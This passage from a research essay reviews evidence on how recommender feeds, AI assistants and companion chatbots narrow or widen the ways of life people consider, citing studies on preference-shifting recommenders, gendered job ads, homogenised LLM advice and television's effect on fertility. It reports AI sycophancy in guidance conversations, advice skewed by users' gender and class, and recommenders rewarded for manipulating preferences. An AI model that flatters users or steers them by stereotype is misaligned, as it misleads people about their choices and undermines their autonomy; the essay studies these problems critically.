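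Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, express the incentive to change users' preferences mathematically. They represent a user's preferences at time t by a vector u and an item by a vector x, and measure the value she gets from engaging with the item as u·x. The system's reward is the sum of these values over time, each calculated from her preferences at that moment. The reward includes no penalty for changing u, so the system gains whenever the new preferences are easier to satisfy, either because more material exists for them or because people with strong preferences engage more.

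Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences change in response to what they see. A recommender trained for long-run engagement made their preferences converge on a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree, which suggests that banning long-run objectives would not remove the problem. The researchers measured unwanted change by how well the chosen items suited the preferences users would have developed without the recommender's influence, which they approximated with a random feed. On this measure, the long-run system did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a system penalised for shifting preferences. These results depend on the assumed rule for how preferences change, and the researchers say that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

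Companies might get similar results without training any model to look ahead. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that engineers repeatedly retrain and tune their systems. If they keep the versions that earn the most, they may end up selecting the ones that shift users in profitable ways.

The best evidence from a deployed feed concerns politics. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. 4,965 users completed it. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Switching the algorithm off for people who already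 had it did not move their views back.

The experiment shows that a real feed can change attitudes, and that the change can last after people stop using that feed. It doesn't show that changing users' views increased engagement on X, as the incentive argument predicts. It also found no significant effect on party identification or well-being, and opinions about Ukraine are very different from a desire to live another way, such as in a commune. The evidence from the sleep campaign is also ambiguous. Luo and colleagues argue that the system found an existing taste for celebrities, but creating that taste would also have raised viewing. A sound theoretical argument and some simulations support the idea that feeds profit by changing what kind of life people want, but it has not yet been demonstrated in a deployed system.

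### Who sees which jobs

Work is a large part of any way of life, and researchers have measured who sees which jobs more carefully than they have measured exposure to communes or religious orders. An early study by the economists Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) followed an advertisement for careers in science and technology that its sponsor meant to be gender-neutral. More men than women saw it. According to *Into the Unknown* (2026), this happened because advertisers compete harder for women's attention, so women cost more to reach. A system that spends its budget on the cheapest available viewers will then show the advertisement to more men, even if no one involved prefers male applicants.

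Later tests found much larger gaps. In 2023 the campaign group Global Witness placed job ads on Facebook in six countries, and men were 91% of those who saw the ads for mechanics, according to HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Facebook's algorithm reinforced gender stereotypes, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (2025). France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion that October, which Meta rejected, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

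Dedicated job boards look far more even-handed. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) created pairs of fictitious job seekers, identical except for gender and a matching name, on China's four largest boards. The two members of a pair saw mostly the same advertisements, with an overlap of 87.6%. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience. The advertisements' wording was also slightly more stereotypically female, with more mentions of patience and carefulness. These gaps existed before the job seekers had clicked on anything, so the boards must have been using the declared gender itself. Over six weeks, as the job seekers applied to the jobs at the top of their lists, the gap in stereotypically female wording grew.

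These results are compatible with Facebook's 91%, because Zhang and Kuhn compared men and women who had already asked for the same occupation, in the same industry and city. By then, most of the selection that matters for a way of life is over. A woman who never thought of becoming a mechanic won't select that occupation on a job board, and an advertisement in her feed is one of the few things that might have given her the idea. The small gaps on job boards are therefore reassuring about the last step of a job search, but much less so about the earlier ones.

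Zhang and Kuhn point out that such steering can make men and women appear to choose stereotypical jobs when they have simply seen different jobs. Similarly, Ana's staying in the town can look like a judgment about a theatre she never saw.

An audit can also miss people or jobs that never reach the stage it examines. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, studied how a public job agency in Barcelona picked candidates for employers. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, yet none appeared in about 497,000 records. The agency kept no record of whom its search software had left out. A check of how fairly it treated the candidates in its records would therefore have found no problem with its treatment of older workers.

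### What viewers ask for

In *当算法“秒懂”，92.8%受访青年有被“支配”的烦恼*, Du Yuanchun (杜园春, 2026) reported a survey by the newspaper *China Youth Daily* in which 92.8% of 1,343 young respondents said that being "controlled" by algorithms troubled them. Frequent recommendations of similar information were among the algorithmic interventions that respondents most disliked, named by 62.1%. Du also described a university applicant, under the pseudonym Lin Zhixuan, who searched a short-video platform for universities that teach artificial intelligence. Related videos then filled his feed. He liked that the platform understood his needs, but was annoyed that he could no longer see anything about other industries.

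The survey is better evidence that people were annoyed than that their lives were narrowed. "Controlled" is a loaded word, and the article doesn't explain how the newspaper and its partner, an online questionnaire company, recruited respondents. Only 13.6% of them, about 180 people, were students, so applicants like Lin were at most a small minority. The survey also doesn't compare what respondents saw with what they would have seen under another system, and Lin's story is a single case.

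Lin's case also supports the standard defence of feeds, that users determine much of what appears. He typed the searches himself and could have typed "nursing degrees" the next day. Another student in the article switched personalised recommendations off. According to X's documentation (2026), the "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts the system has found elsewhere. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep only 75% of their score, according to JOPR. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of Google's search engine and YouTube that found little evidence of filter bubbles, feeds that show people only what they already agree with. They also cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes.

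This defence is right about a good deal. A person who follows forty football accounts and no farmers will see football under almost any system, and it would be odd to blame the curator. But their own experiment on X weakens the part of the defence that relies on subscriptions. Among people who started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm later followed conservative accounts, against 8.0% of those who didn't switch. People who followed activists they had found through the algorithm kept following them after switching it off. That may be why removing an algorithm seems to do nothing, since users still see posts from accounts they found through it. The 3.7-point difference is modest, but it arose in seven weeks, and many people have used such feeds for a decade.

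Clicks and replies also don't reliably show what a person would ask for. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that found X's feed treats outrage as if it were interest. If Ana replies to the thread about cults because it angers her, the system may show her more such threads, and an observer would see a feed that faithfully follows her behaviour. Searches are a better guide to what she wants because she starts them herself. She can only search for what she can name, though, so a search could bring Lin's other subjects back into view but could not introduce Ana to a theatre she has never heard of.

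## How AI assistants and companions select life paths

Ana cannot search for a theatre she has never heard of, but she can ask an AI assistant what else she might do with her life. The assistant runs on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to produce likely continuations of what someone types. It might suggest coaching, teaching abroad, a farming commune and a nursing degree, with a sentence or two on each.

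A feed picks from clips that people have uploaded, so an auditor could in principle list everything it left out, but an assistant has no such stock. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call language models "emergent choice architects" because they make up a short list on the spot, without a shop manager or editor deciding what goes on it. The researchers asked six commercial models to recommend things such as cordless drills, cruises and cat food, and repeated each request in fresh sessions. The lists varied between sessions and often omitted established brands. A brand's prominence had more to do with how much people searched for it and discussed it online than with its popularity. If the same holds for ways of life, the religious order is again at a disadvantage, because its members have no phones and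 post very little online.

Brands missing from the ordinary lists could still appear when a request mentioned something distinctive about them. So a model may have learned a lot about the travelling theatre and still hardly ever mention it. Suppose the theatre appears in 2% of the lists the assistant would give Ana. If she asks once, she will almost certainly miss it, and if she asks five times, she has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. An auditor who asked 20 times would miss it about two times in three, and might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned about such a theatre.

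### Why rare lives drop out

Language models often give common answers even more frequently than those answers appear in their training text. Suppose that, in the text a model learned from, half the people in Ana's position take up coaching, 30% join a commune, 15% enter a religious order and 5% join a theatre. A model that reproduced those proportions would suggest the theatre to one person in 20. But developers can turn down a setting called temperature, which controls how random the answers are. At a temperature of one half, the model in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to total 100%. Coaching then rises to 68%, and the theatre falls to 0.7%, or about one person in 150. At a temperature of zero, the model suggests coaching to everyone.

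Real models show a similar pattern, whatever its cause. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) compared feedback on student essays and found commands in 47% of human comments and 73% of the models'. Questions were uncommon in the human feedback and rarer still in the models'. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models repeat themselves on open-ended questions and also resemble one another, and *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found this clustering in every language it covered. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, answers from the same model scored 0.857 and answers from different models scored 0.750. Ana would therefore get somewhat more variety by asking a second assistant than by asking the first again.

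*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the evidence is weaker than it looks. The original paper compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions, and any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. The 2026 paper attributes much, but not all, of the measured sameness to this comparison. It also found that changing the prompt reliably makes the answers more varied, whereas the original paper had called for changes in training.

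When people ask an assistant how to live, whether its answers favour the same kind of life matters more than whether they use the same words. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave three models 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town, and made them choose between two options each time. All three models favoured options that represented exploration and growth over those that represented benevolence and connection. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5% of the choices unchanged, so the order does not explain the preference. On this evidence, an assistant would be more likely to steer Ana towards the theatre than the commune. However, a forced choice between two options is a poor substitute for a conversation, and the researchers relied on one of the three models to reduce each option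 to a single value.

AI advice can also differ from what people around the user believe. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave three models dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and an eldest child moving abroad, on behalf of users from ten countries. The advice was more individualist than local survey answers by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale, and by 1.85 points for Nigeria. Japan was the exception, since the models treated Japanese users as more group-minded than surveys show. The exact figures are uncertain because they compare a machine's grading of advice with people's answers to survey questions about such things as divorce. *Evaluating LLMs for Career Guidance* (2025) found that several models gave generic, mainstream career templates to students in ten African countries, even when the prompt named the country.

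Advice may not need to match average local opinion. A Nigerian woman who asks an assistant whether to keep her career after marriage may be asking because she disagrees with her neighbours, whose opinion she already knows. The bigger problem is that people in ten countries with different customs hear much the same alternative to local opinion.

### When the assistant chooses

People can also let an assistant choose for them. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) compares these choices with the ones people make themselves. It measures how distinctive a person's choices are, based on how few other people make them, and how widely they range.

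The first study used old Facebook data from 1,000 American users. For each user, the researchers drew 50 pairs of pages that the user already followed and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which page in each pair to follow next. They tested it as a generic agent, with no information about the user, and as a personalised agent, with the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line profile based on past status updates. Since the user already followed both pages, a random pick from each pair served as the human baseline.

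In the second study, 348 people each chose 10 to 15 films from a catalogue of 150, and did the same for books and podcasts. Everyone could see the whole catalogue, but some saw it in random order, some in an order chosen by a generic model and some in an order chosen by a model that had a profile of them. Agents then made selections from the same catalogues. The personalised agent used a summary of the participant's past messages to ChatGPT.

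The table shows how much the agents' choices differed from the human ones, in standard deviations. Topical diversity measures how evenly the choices are spread across categories. Films spread equally over six genres score 1, and films split equally between two of the six score 0.39. For the Facebook pages, psychological diversity measures how much their followers' personalities vary, and for the catalogues, it measures how different the chosen items are from one another.

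| Measure | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness, Facebook pages | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Distinctiveness, catalogues | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Topical diversity, Facebook pages | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Topical diversity, catalogues | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Psychological diversity, Facebook pages | +0.12 | −0.09 |
| Psychological diversity, catalogues | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent offered everyone much the same broad mixture. This made people's choices more alike, drastically so in the second study, but on most measures it also gave each person a more varied selection than they would have made themselves. The personalised agent kept people's choices more distinct from one another but narrowed each person's range, though in the second study only slightly and on one of two measures. Further tests found that agents reduced the variety of choices more when they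 picked items one at a time instead of as a batch. An assistant that plans Ana's life month by month is closer to picking one at a time.

Reordering the full catalogue had almost no effect on how distinctive or diverse people's own choices were, apart from a small difference in distinctiveness between the random and personalised orders. This suggests that people who can see every option, and have time to look, will look beyond the first row. If so, an auditor of Ana's assistant should worry more about which lives it leaves out than about the order in which it lists the rest.

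That inference has limits. People can browse 150 films in one sitting, but in a feed with millions of candidates, almost no one will scroll to the clip ranked ten-thousandth. The order of the films could also have changed which ones people picked without changing how unusual or varied their selections were. And the agents in the study made the whole choice for the person, so Matz and colleagues did not test the arrangement most like Ana's, in which an assistant names five options and the person picks one.

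Choosing a way of life also differs from choosing a film or a Facebook page. If Ana picks a dull film, she loses two hours and can watch a different one tomorrow. She will lead only a few lives, so the closest equivalent to a diverse collection of films is the range of lives she seriously considers. She would probably search much harder for a way of life than for a podcast, which would weaken the assistant's influence. But if the assistant's list of options is poor, she may not find out for years.

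### Advice that depends on who is asking

The personalised agents in these studies had real information about each person. When a model has little information about someone, it tends to rely on what it has learned about people of the same sex or class.

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 86,000 requests for advice on negotiating a job offer, varying the candidate's gender while holding qualifications constant. In the larger of their two studies, only the name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. The odds that a model gave remote work a higher priority were 2.3 times as high for women as for men, and the figure for parental leave was similar. The models were more likely to mention company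 shares and relocation help to men. In the smaller study, which used open-ended requests, 80% of the mentions of childcare support came in advice to women, although no candidate had mentioned children.

A woman reading this advice would see nothing wrong with it, because asking for parental leave is reasonable. She could notice the difference only by comparing her list with a man's. Over several jobs, the two lists could lead women to arrange their lives around the home and men to arrange theirs around promotion. Born and colleagues measured only the advice, so nobody yet knows how many users would follow it for that long.

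Models also judge school students' prospects differently by class. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) collected 243,000 answers from six models playing a school counsellor, about students who differed only in a label such as "low-income" or "affluent". Given only the label, the models rated low-income students' prospects after school 0.59 points lower than an unlabelled student's on a four-point scale, and affluent students' prospects 0.39 points higher. But they were more optimistic about college for African American girls, whom teachers tend to underestimate, than for unlabelled students.

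In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) asked three small open models to recommend universities to 360 invented students from 40 countries. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for institutions in the United States or Britain. The models steered women towards social sciences and men towards engineering, and suggested more prestigious universities to richer students. Larger models may well do better, but companies that want a cheap admissions chatbot have reason to use small ones.

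Advice should be tailored to a student who has said what she can afford or what she wants. A counsellor who told every student to apply to the same expensive university would be useless to most of them. In these audits, however, the models inferred people's means and wishes from a label, and a guess that suits the average member of a group can still be wrong for the person asking.

Adamczyk and colleagues found that providing concrete details, such as grades and attendance, reduced the average bias from 0.19 points to 0.07. So a student can get fairer advice by telling the assistant more about herself, if she knows to do so. But the assistant may also use those details to narrow her choices, as Matz and colleagues' personalised agents did.

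### One adviser for everything

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from March and April 2026. After repeat users were removed, about 6% of the remaining conversations, or roughly 38,000, came from people asking what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to move halfway across the world. Health made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

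People might once have taken different questions to a doctor, a careers teacher, a friend and a bank clerk. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that language models are natural candidates to become everyone's default adviser on all such questions. It cites an experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns above the columnists' answers, though most still preferred to discuss their own problems with a human. Separate advisers also have prejudices, but they don't all share the same ones. If Ana's mother wants her to stay and her old teacher thinks she should travel, she can see from their disagreement that she has a choice to make. An assistant with a consistent bias could take the same side on her work, her marriage and her move without her noticing the pattern.

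The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether people act on such advice in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 2,302 people in Britain talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% of people said they had followed the advice even when it was high-stakes, as judged by its consequences, how hard it was to reverse and how long it would take.

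Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately after the conversation, and no different at the follow-up. Those who had followed the advice rated it about one point higher on a five-point scale for making them feel better, but the gap was just as large for advice about hobbies. People tended to speak well of advice they had taken on either subject, so their approval is weak evidence that the advice was good.

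The trial relied on people's own reports of their actions, and two or three weeks is too short for a career change to bring benefits. The researchers also filtered out harmful messages, which ordinary users could have received. Still, after a single short conversation with a model released in 2024, most participants reported acting on its suggestions.

An assistant can also fail by suggesting nothing new, for example through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which users sought guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users pushed back against what Claude had told them, the rate was 18%, twice the rate when they didn't. Anthropic used these findings to train its next models, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships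 half as often as its predecessor. Another Claude model did the grading, and Claude's users do not represent the public.

A sycophantic assistant approves of whichever option Ana already leans towards, whether that is staying in the town or joining the religious order. Since it would approve equally whether her plan was good or bad, its approval is no evidence either way. The approval may also stop her from looking further, leaving her with the option she came with and the impression that an impartial adviser has examined it.

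Even an assistant that takes no side can affect which considerations feel important. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 American adults advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked the dilemma over with a model instructed not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed text of AI-written considerations. Those who had the conversation then gave more weight to personal aims, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The effect was moderate, about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and was gone by the next task. The conversations did not make people's advice detectably more alike. A shift that fades so quickly would matter little to someone who thinks for a year about joining a commune, but it could matter more to someone who consults the assistant just before each small decision.

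### Companions

Companions are chatbots that people use for company, often with a fixed character and a memory of past conversations. They can influence a person's choice of life in the same ways as an assistant, and also by becoming part of that life.

Attachment can form quickly. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. Participants felt closer to it each day, came to think it more competent and became more willing to take its advice, even when it remembered nothing about them. Both this group and the group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations ended the week less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. In a third group, whose chatbot worked from a questionnaire, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers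 suggest that a chatbot relying on questionnaire answers seems more like a machine, which makes it harder to treat as a substitute for a friend.

In a longer study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had chatted intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and later used the chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. At the follow-up, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower well-being.

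The links are weak. Users who chatted one standard deviation more intensely than average spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives a loss of only about 0.02 standard deviations of well-being through reduced time with people. The researchers controlled for earlier well-being and earlier chatbot use, but they measured the later chatting, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so loneliness may have led to the chatting instead of the other way round.

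If companions do displace human contact, they could also narrow the range of ways of life a person encounters, though neither study measured this. Ana might learn about the commune from a colleague whose sister lives there, but she won't meet the colleague if she spends her evenings at home with a companion. Even if the companion told her about communes, it couldn't take her to one for the weekend.

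Companies that sell AI companions also have a stake in which life Ana chooses. If she joins the order that bans phones, the company loses a customer. If the company keeps whichever version of the companion retains the most users, as engineers do with feeds, it might end up with one that slightly discourages lives without phones, even if nobody instructed it to disparage religious orders. There is no evidence so far that this has happened.

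### The case that assistants widen the menu

Even before AI assistants, most people chose from far less than the full range of lives. Schneier's 2023 essay *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* presents an idea he developed with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. In information theory, a "lossy" channel is one that loses information. A restaurant menu is such a channel, because diners have complicated tastes and the kitchen could cook many things, but only a list of a few dozen dishes connects the two. Employers similarly judge applicants by grades and diplomas. An AI system that knew in detail what a person wanted and what was available could match the two without such a list.

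The argument extends to ways of life. A careers office with 12 leaflets is a bottleneck, and so is a village where everyone farms or fishes. Ana could tell an assistant that she likes hard physical work and singing, hates living alone and doesn't mind being poor. No leaflet covers that combination, but the assistant might suggest a monastery with a farm. Schneier admits that such systems would need to know a worrying amount about people. The essay also warns against leaving AI to work out what to do, though that warning is about politics.

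Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, agrees that AI can help people find options they would have missed and prompt them to reflect on what they want. Someone who picks from an assistant's short list can be rational even if a better option exists, when the likely gain from finding it doesn't justify the effort of searching. But Villiger assumes that the system is unbiased, and sees a limit even then. If joining the order would change what Ana values, there are no data from which an assistant could work out how much she would value life there. The assistant could therefore suggest the order, but not tell her whether to join.

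The case that AI assistants widen people's options is strongest for those with nobody else to ask. In Anthropic's sample, some users said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Only 22% of people in the sample mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have done so without mentioning it. If someone's only adviser is a parent set on one career, even a slanted list of five gives them more options. In the audits, one of the small models that favoured American and British universities still named 481 universities in 58 countries over the whole test, more than most school counsellors could. A student who asks for three universities will see only three of these, but all three may be new to them.

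Ana can also ask an assistant for ways of life unlike any she has mentioned, which she could not do with a search engine. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts can increase variety, which suggests that this would often work. But she has to think to ask, and the assistant has to give her more than its next most likely answers.

Each person can hear about more ways of life in this way while different people's options become more alike. The generic agent similarly chose a wider range of films for each person but nearly the same films for everyone. Ana might hear about five ways of life instead of two, while her neighbours hear about the same five. If the theatre is not among them, fewer people will join it, and in time there will be fewer actors who can show others what that life is like.

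## Whether seeing a way of life changes what people choose

If Ana and her neighbours never hear of the theatre, they miss out only if some of them would have joined it. Plenty of people enjoy films about monks without wanting to become monks. Money, family and habit may matter so much more than exposure that changing which ways of life people see would leave most lives as they were.

It is hard to tell whether seeing a way of life changes what people choose by comparing those who have seen it with those who haven't, because people look for what already attracts them. Someone who has watched forty theatre clips probably liked theatre beforehand. The useful studies are those in which something other than the viewer's interest, such as the range of a television transmitter, determined what she saw.

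### When television reached some places first

Brazil's fertility rate fell from 5.8 children per woman in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991. The government had no population control policy, and for a while advertising contraceptives was illegal. Over the same period, the share of households with a television rose from 8% to 81%, and much of the country watched the Globo network's evening soap operas, or novelas.

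In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) asked whether the novelas had contributed to the fall in fertility. They coded the plots of 115 novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Of the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one. The novelas did not explicitly address family planning, and apparently nobody intended the small families to promote it. Several writers opposed the military government and wanted to spread ideas about freedom and women's independence. Also, a plot about four or five families becomes unmanageable if each has six children. So a curator can show tens of millions of people one kind of family partly because it is easier to write.

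The television network Globo's signal covered 4 of Brazil's 3,659 statistical areas in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. Researchers could therefore compare births in the same area before and after the signal arrived, using other areas to account for the national decline in births. Coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, or about 6% of the average, which is roughly the difference associated with two more years of schooling. The effect was not significant for women under 25, but the chance fell by 8% at ages 25 to 34 and by 11% at ages 35 to 44. This pattern suggests that women stopped having children earlier rather than starting later. The effect was larger in poorer and less educated households.

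Over 35 childbearing years, 0.6 percentage points a year adds up to about 0.2 children per woman. That is a real change in how people live, but a small part of the fall of 2.9.

Globo reached the more developed areas first, and women there already had fewer children, so the lower birth rates might not be due to Globo. Comparing each area with itself over time removes any difference that stays constant, but it would not help if areas happened to modernise just as the transmitters arrived. La Ferrara and colleagues have good answers to this. Politicians handed out broadcasting licences largely as patronage, births did not start to fall before the signal came, and the future arrival of Globo did not predict an area's current births. The speed of the change is still slightly odd. The birth rate dropped as soon as Globo entered and then stayed lower by about the same amount, whereas one might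 expect a taste for small families to build up over years of viewing. Something else that came with the signal, such as advertising for consumer goods, could have caused part of the drop.

Three further results suggest that the novelas themselves had an effect. Among 366 sampled areas, 33% of those with Globo had the name of a main character from that year's novelas among the 20 most common names for children born in 1994, compared with 8.5% of those without Globo. A rival network, SBT, which relied on imported programmes that Brazilians did not see as realistic portrayals of their own society, had no significant effect on births. Globo's effect on births was also stronger for women within four years of the age of a leading character in that year's novelas.

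The researchers call this evidence "only suggestive". Only 47 of the 366 areas lacked the signal in 1994. Naming a baby after a character is also easy, so the names show that people watched and borrowed from what they saw, but not that they planned their families accordingly. The result about age is harder to explain away, because there is no particular reason to expect a refrigerator advertisement to affect 35-year-olds more in a year when the heroine was 35.

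*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2007) used a similar design in India, where popular serials showed city women who had jobs, ran businesses and controlled money. The survey followed households in 180 villages from 2001 to 2003, during which 21 of the villages got cable television. Women in those villages became less likely to say that a husband may beat his wife or that they wanted their next child to be a boy. They also reported more say in household decisions and had fewer births, and more girls went to school. Between 45% and 70% of the gap between rural and urban areas disappeared within two years, although the average village had received cable only six or seven months before the next interviews.

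These results have held up less well. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and mostly reproduced the numbers, but found several reasons to trust the results less. The survey had asked about six situations in which a husband might beat his wife. After cable arrived, women accepted beating in 0.16 fewer of them on average, which sounds much smaller than half the gap between village and city. A third of that drop came from a single question, which the original paper had misdescribed. The share of women who rejected beating in every situation did not change. Women without schooling, who made up 54% of the sample, barely changed their answers.

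Iversen and Palmer-Jones also doubt that 21 villages are enough. A study with so few has low statistical power, so it would usually miss a real effect of this size. Any significant result it produces is more likely than usual to be a fluke. They consider the evidence on school enrolment too weak to support the original claim.

The results from the two countries also differ on whom television affects, since the least educated responded most in Brazil and hardly at all in India. This may be partly because women without schooling in the Indian villages watched less television. The Brazilian study is the stronger evidence here because it covers thousands of areas over two decades and counts births. As Jensen and Oster acknowledge, a woman's answers about beating may reflect what she thinks the interviewer wants to hear, a problem that doesn't arise with births.

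### Years of contact and two hours of film

Television shows people a way of life from a distance, whereas *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) studied children who grew up near inventors. The study linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors and traced many of them to their parents and home towns. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Ability, as far as a school test can measure it, accounted for less than a third of the gap between rich and poor. Poor children at the top of their class in mathematics at about age eight were still much less likely to become inventors than rich children who did equally well.

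The researchers then looked at what people invented. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to hold computing patents, and those from Minneapolis, which has many medical device makers, were especially likely to hold medical device patents. The pattern persisted across 445 narrow fields. For example, a child whose parents held a patent in amplifiers was much more likely to patent in amplifiers than in antennas. Girls were more likely to invent in a field if more women in their area did so, but the number of men made no difference.

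This detail rules out most of the simpler explanations. Good schools or a gift for engineering might make a child an inventor, but they would be unlikely to lead her to amplifiers in particular, or to have an effect only when the local inventors were women. Bell and colleagues also studied families that moved, and found that the younger children were when they moved to an inventive area, the more likely they were to become inventors. By their estimate, growing up in a place like Austin instead of New Orleans raises a child's chance of becoming an inventor by 37%. That estimate assumes that families who move when a child is five do not differ in relevant ways from those who move when the child is fifteen.

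These children had much more than a glimpse of a career. A girl with an engineer next door may get help with homework, a summer job and an introduction to an employer, and the researchers do not try to separate the effects of this help from the effect of simply knowing that the career exists. So the study supports the idea that living among people who follow a way of life draws others into it. It gives little reason to expect the same of a clip, and a retired acrobat living in Ana's town might do more for the theatre than anything in her feed.

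A short exposure can apparently still matter when it comes at the right moment. For *Role models in movies*, Riley (2021) took 1,500 secondary school students in Kampala to the cinema shortly before their national exams. A random half saw *Queen of Katwe*, the true story of a girl from the city's slums who becomes a chess champion, and the others saw a fantasy film about children with paranormal powers. The second film controlled for the excitement of the outing, since most of the students had rarely or never been to a cinema.

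Among the younger students, who sat their exams a week later, 85% of those who saw *Queen of Katwe* passed mathematics, compared with 73% of the others. The gain was largest among girls and among students who had done badly in a mock exam. The film did not improve the younger students' total scores. Girls who saw it were about 11 percentage points more likely to finish upper secondary school, up from 21%. In the older group, the share of girls admitted to a public university rose by 12 percentage points, from 25%.

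If the last figure is right, two hours in a cinema increased the number of girls going to university by almost half, which is hard to take at face value. The margin of error runs from about 2 points to 22, and Riley describes the university results as only suggestive. Every group also saw a film, so part of the difference could come from harm done by the fantasy film, though this seems unlikely. But part of the effect is easier to explain. A student who fails mathematics usually cannot continue to upper secondary school, so a small push in the week before the exam can have consequences for years.

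The students did not simply copy what they saw. The heroine learns to read and goes to school so that she can play in chess tournaments, and the film never mentions university. Riley thinks it more likely that the film raised students' ambitions or weakened a stereotype about girls and mathematics, but had only administrative records, which cannot confirm this or show whether anybody took up chess. A curator who looked only at the life shown in a film could therefore wrongly predict how it would affect people's lives.

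### Feed experiments measure politics over weeks

The best field experiments on feeds assign them to people at random, so they share the main strength of Riley's design. But they have mainly measured political attitudes, over a period of weeks. Switching the algorithm on shifted political opinions modestly in the seven-week experiment on X, while switching it off had no detectable effect on them in the Facebook and Instagram experiment.

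The null result for party identification on X is more relevant here than the shift in opinions, because many people keep a party, like a way of life, for decades. It is some evidence that feeds affect passing opinions more easily than lasting commitments. But even people who were going to change parties might not do so within seven weeks.

The study period is too short for most of the choices that make up a way of life. Somebody who decided in the first week to have a child would not have one until long after the last questionnaire. Other research on AI has different limits. The British trial of AI advice asked people only two or three weeks later whether they had acted on it. The audits of job advertisements recorded who saw an advertisement for mechanics, but not whether those people went on to work as mechanics.

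An experiment that ran for long enough would also have to be very large. Suppose 9% of women would ordinarily have a baby in a given year, and a feed lowers that to 8.4%, a drop as large as the effect in Brazil. Researchers would need to follow about 35,000 women in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The experiment on X had 4,965 participants. Even if all of them had been women of childbearing age, split into two equal groups, it could have reliably detected only a change of at least about 2.3 percentage points, nearly four times the Brazilian effect.

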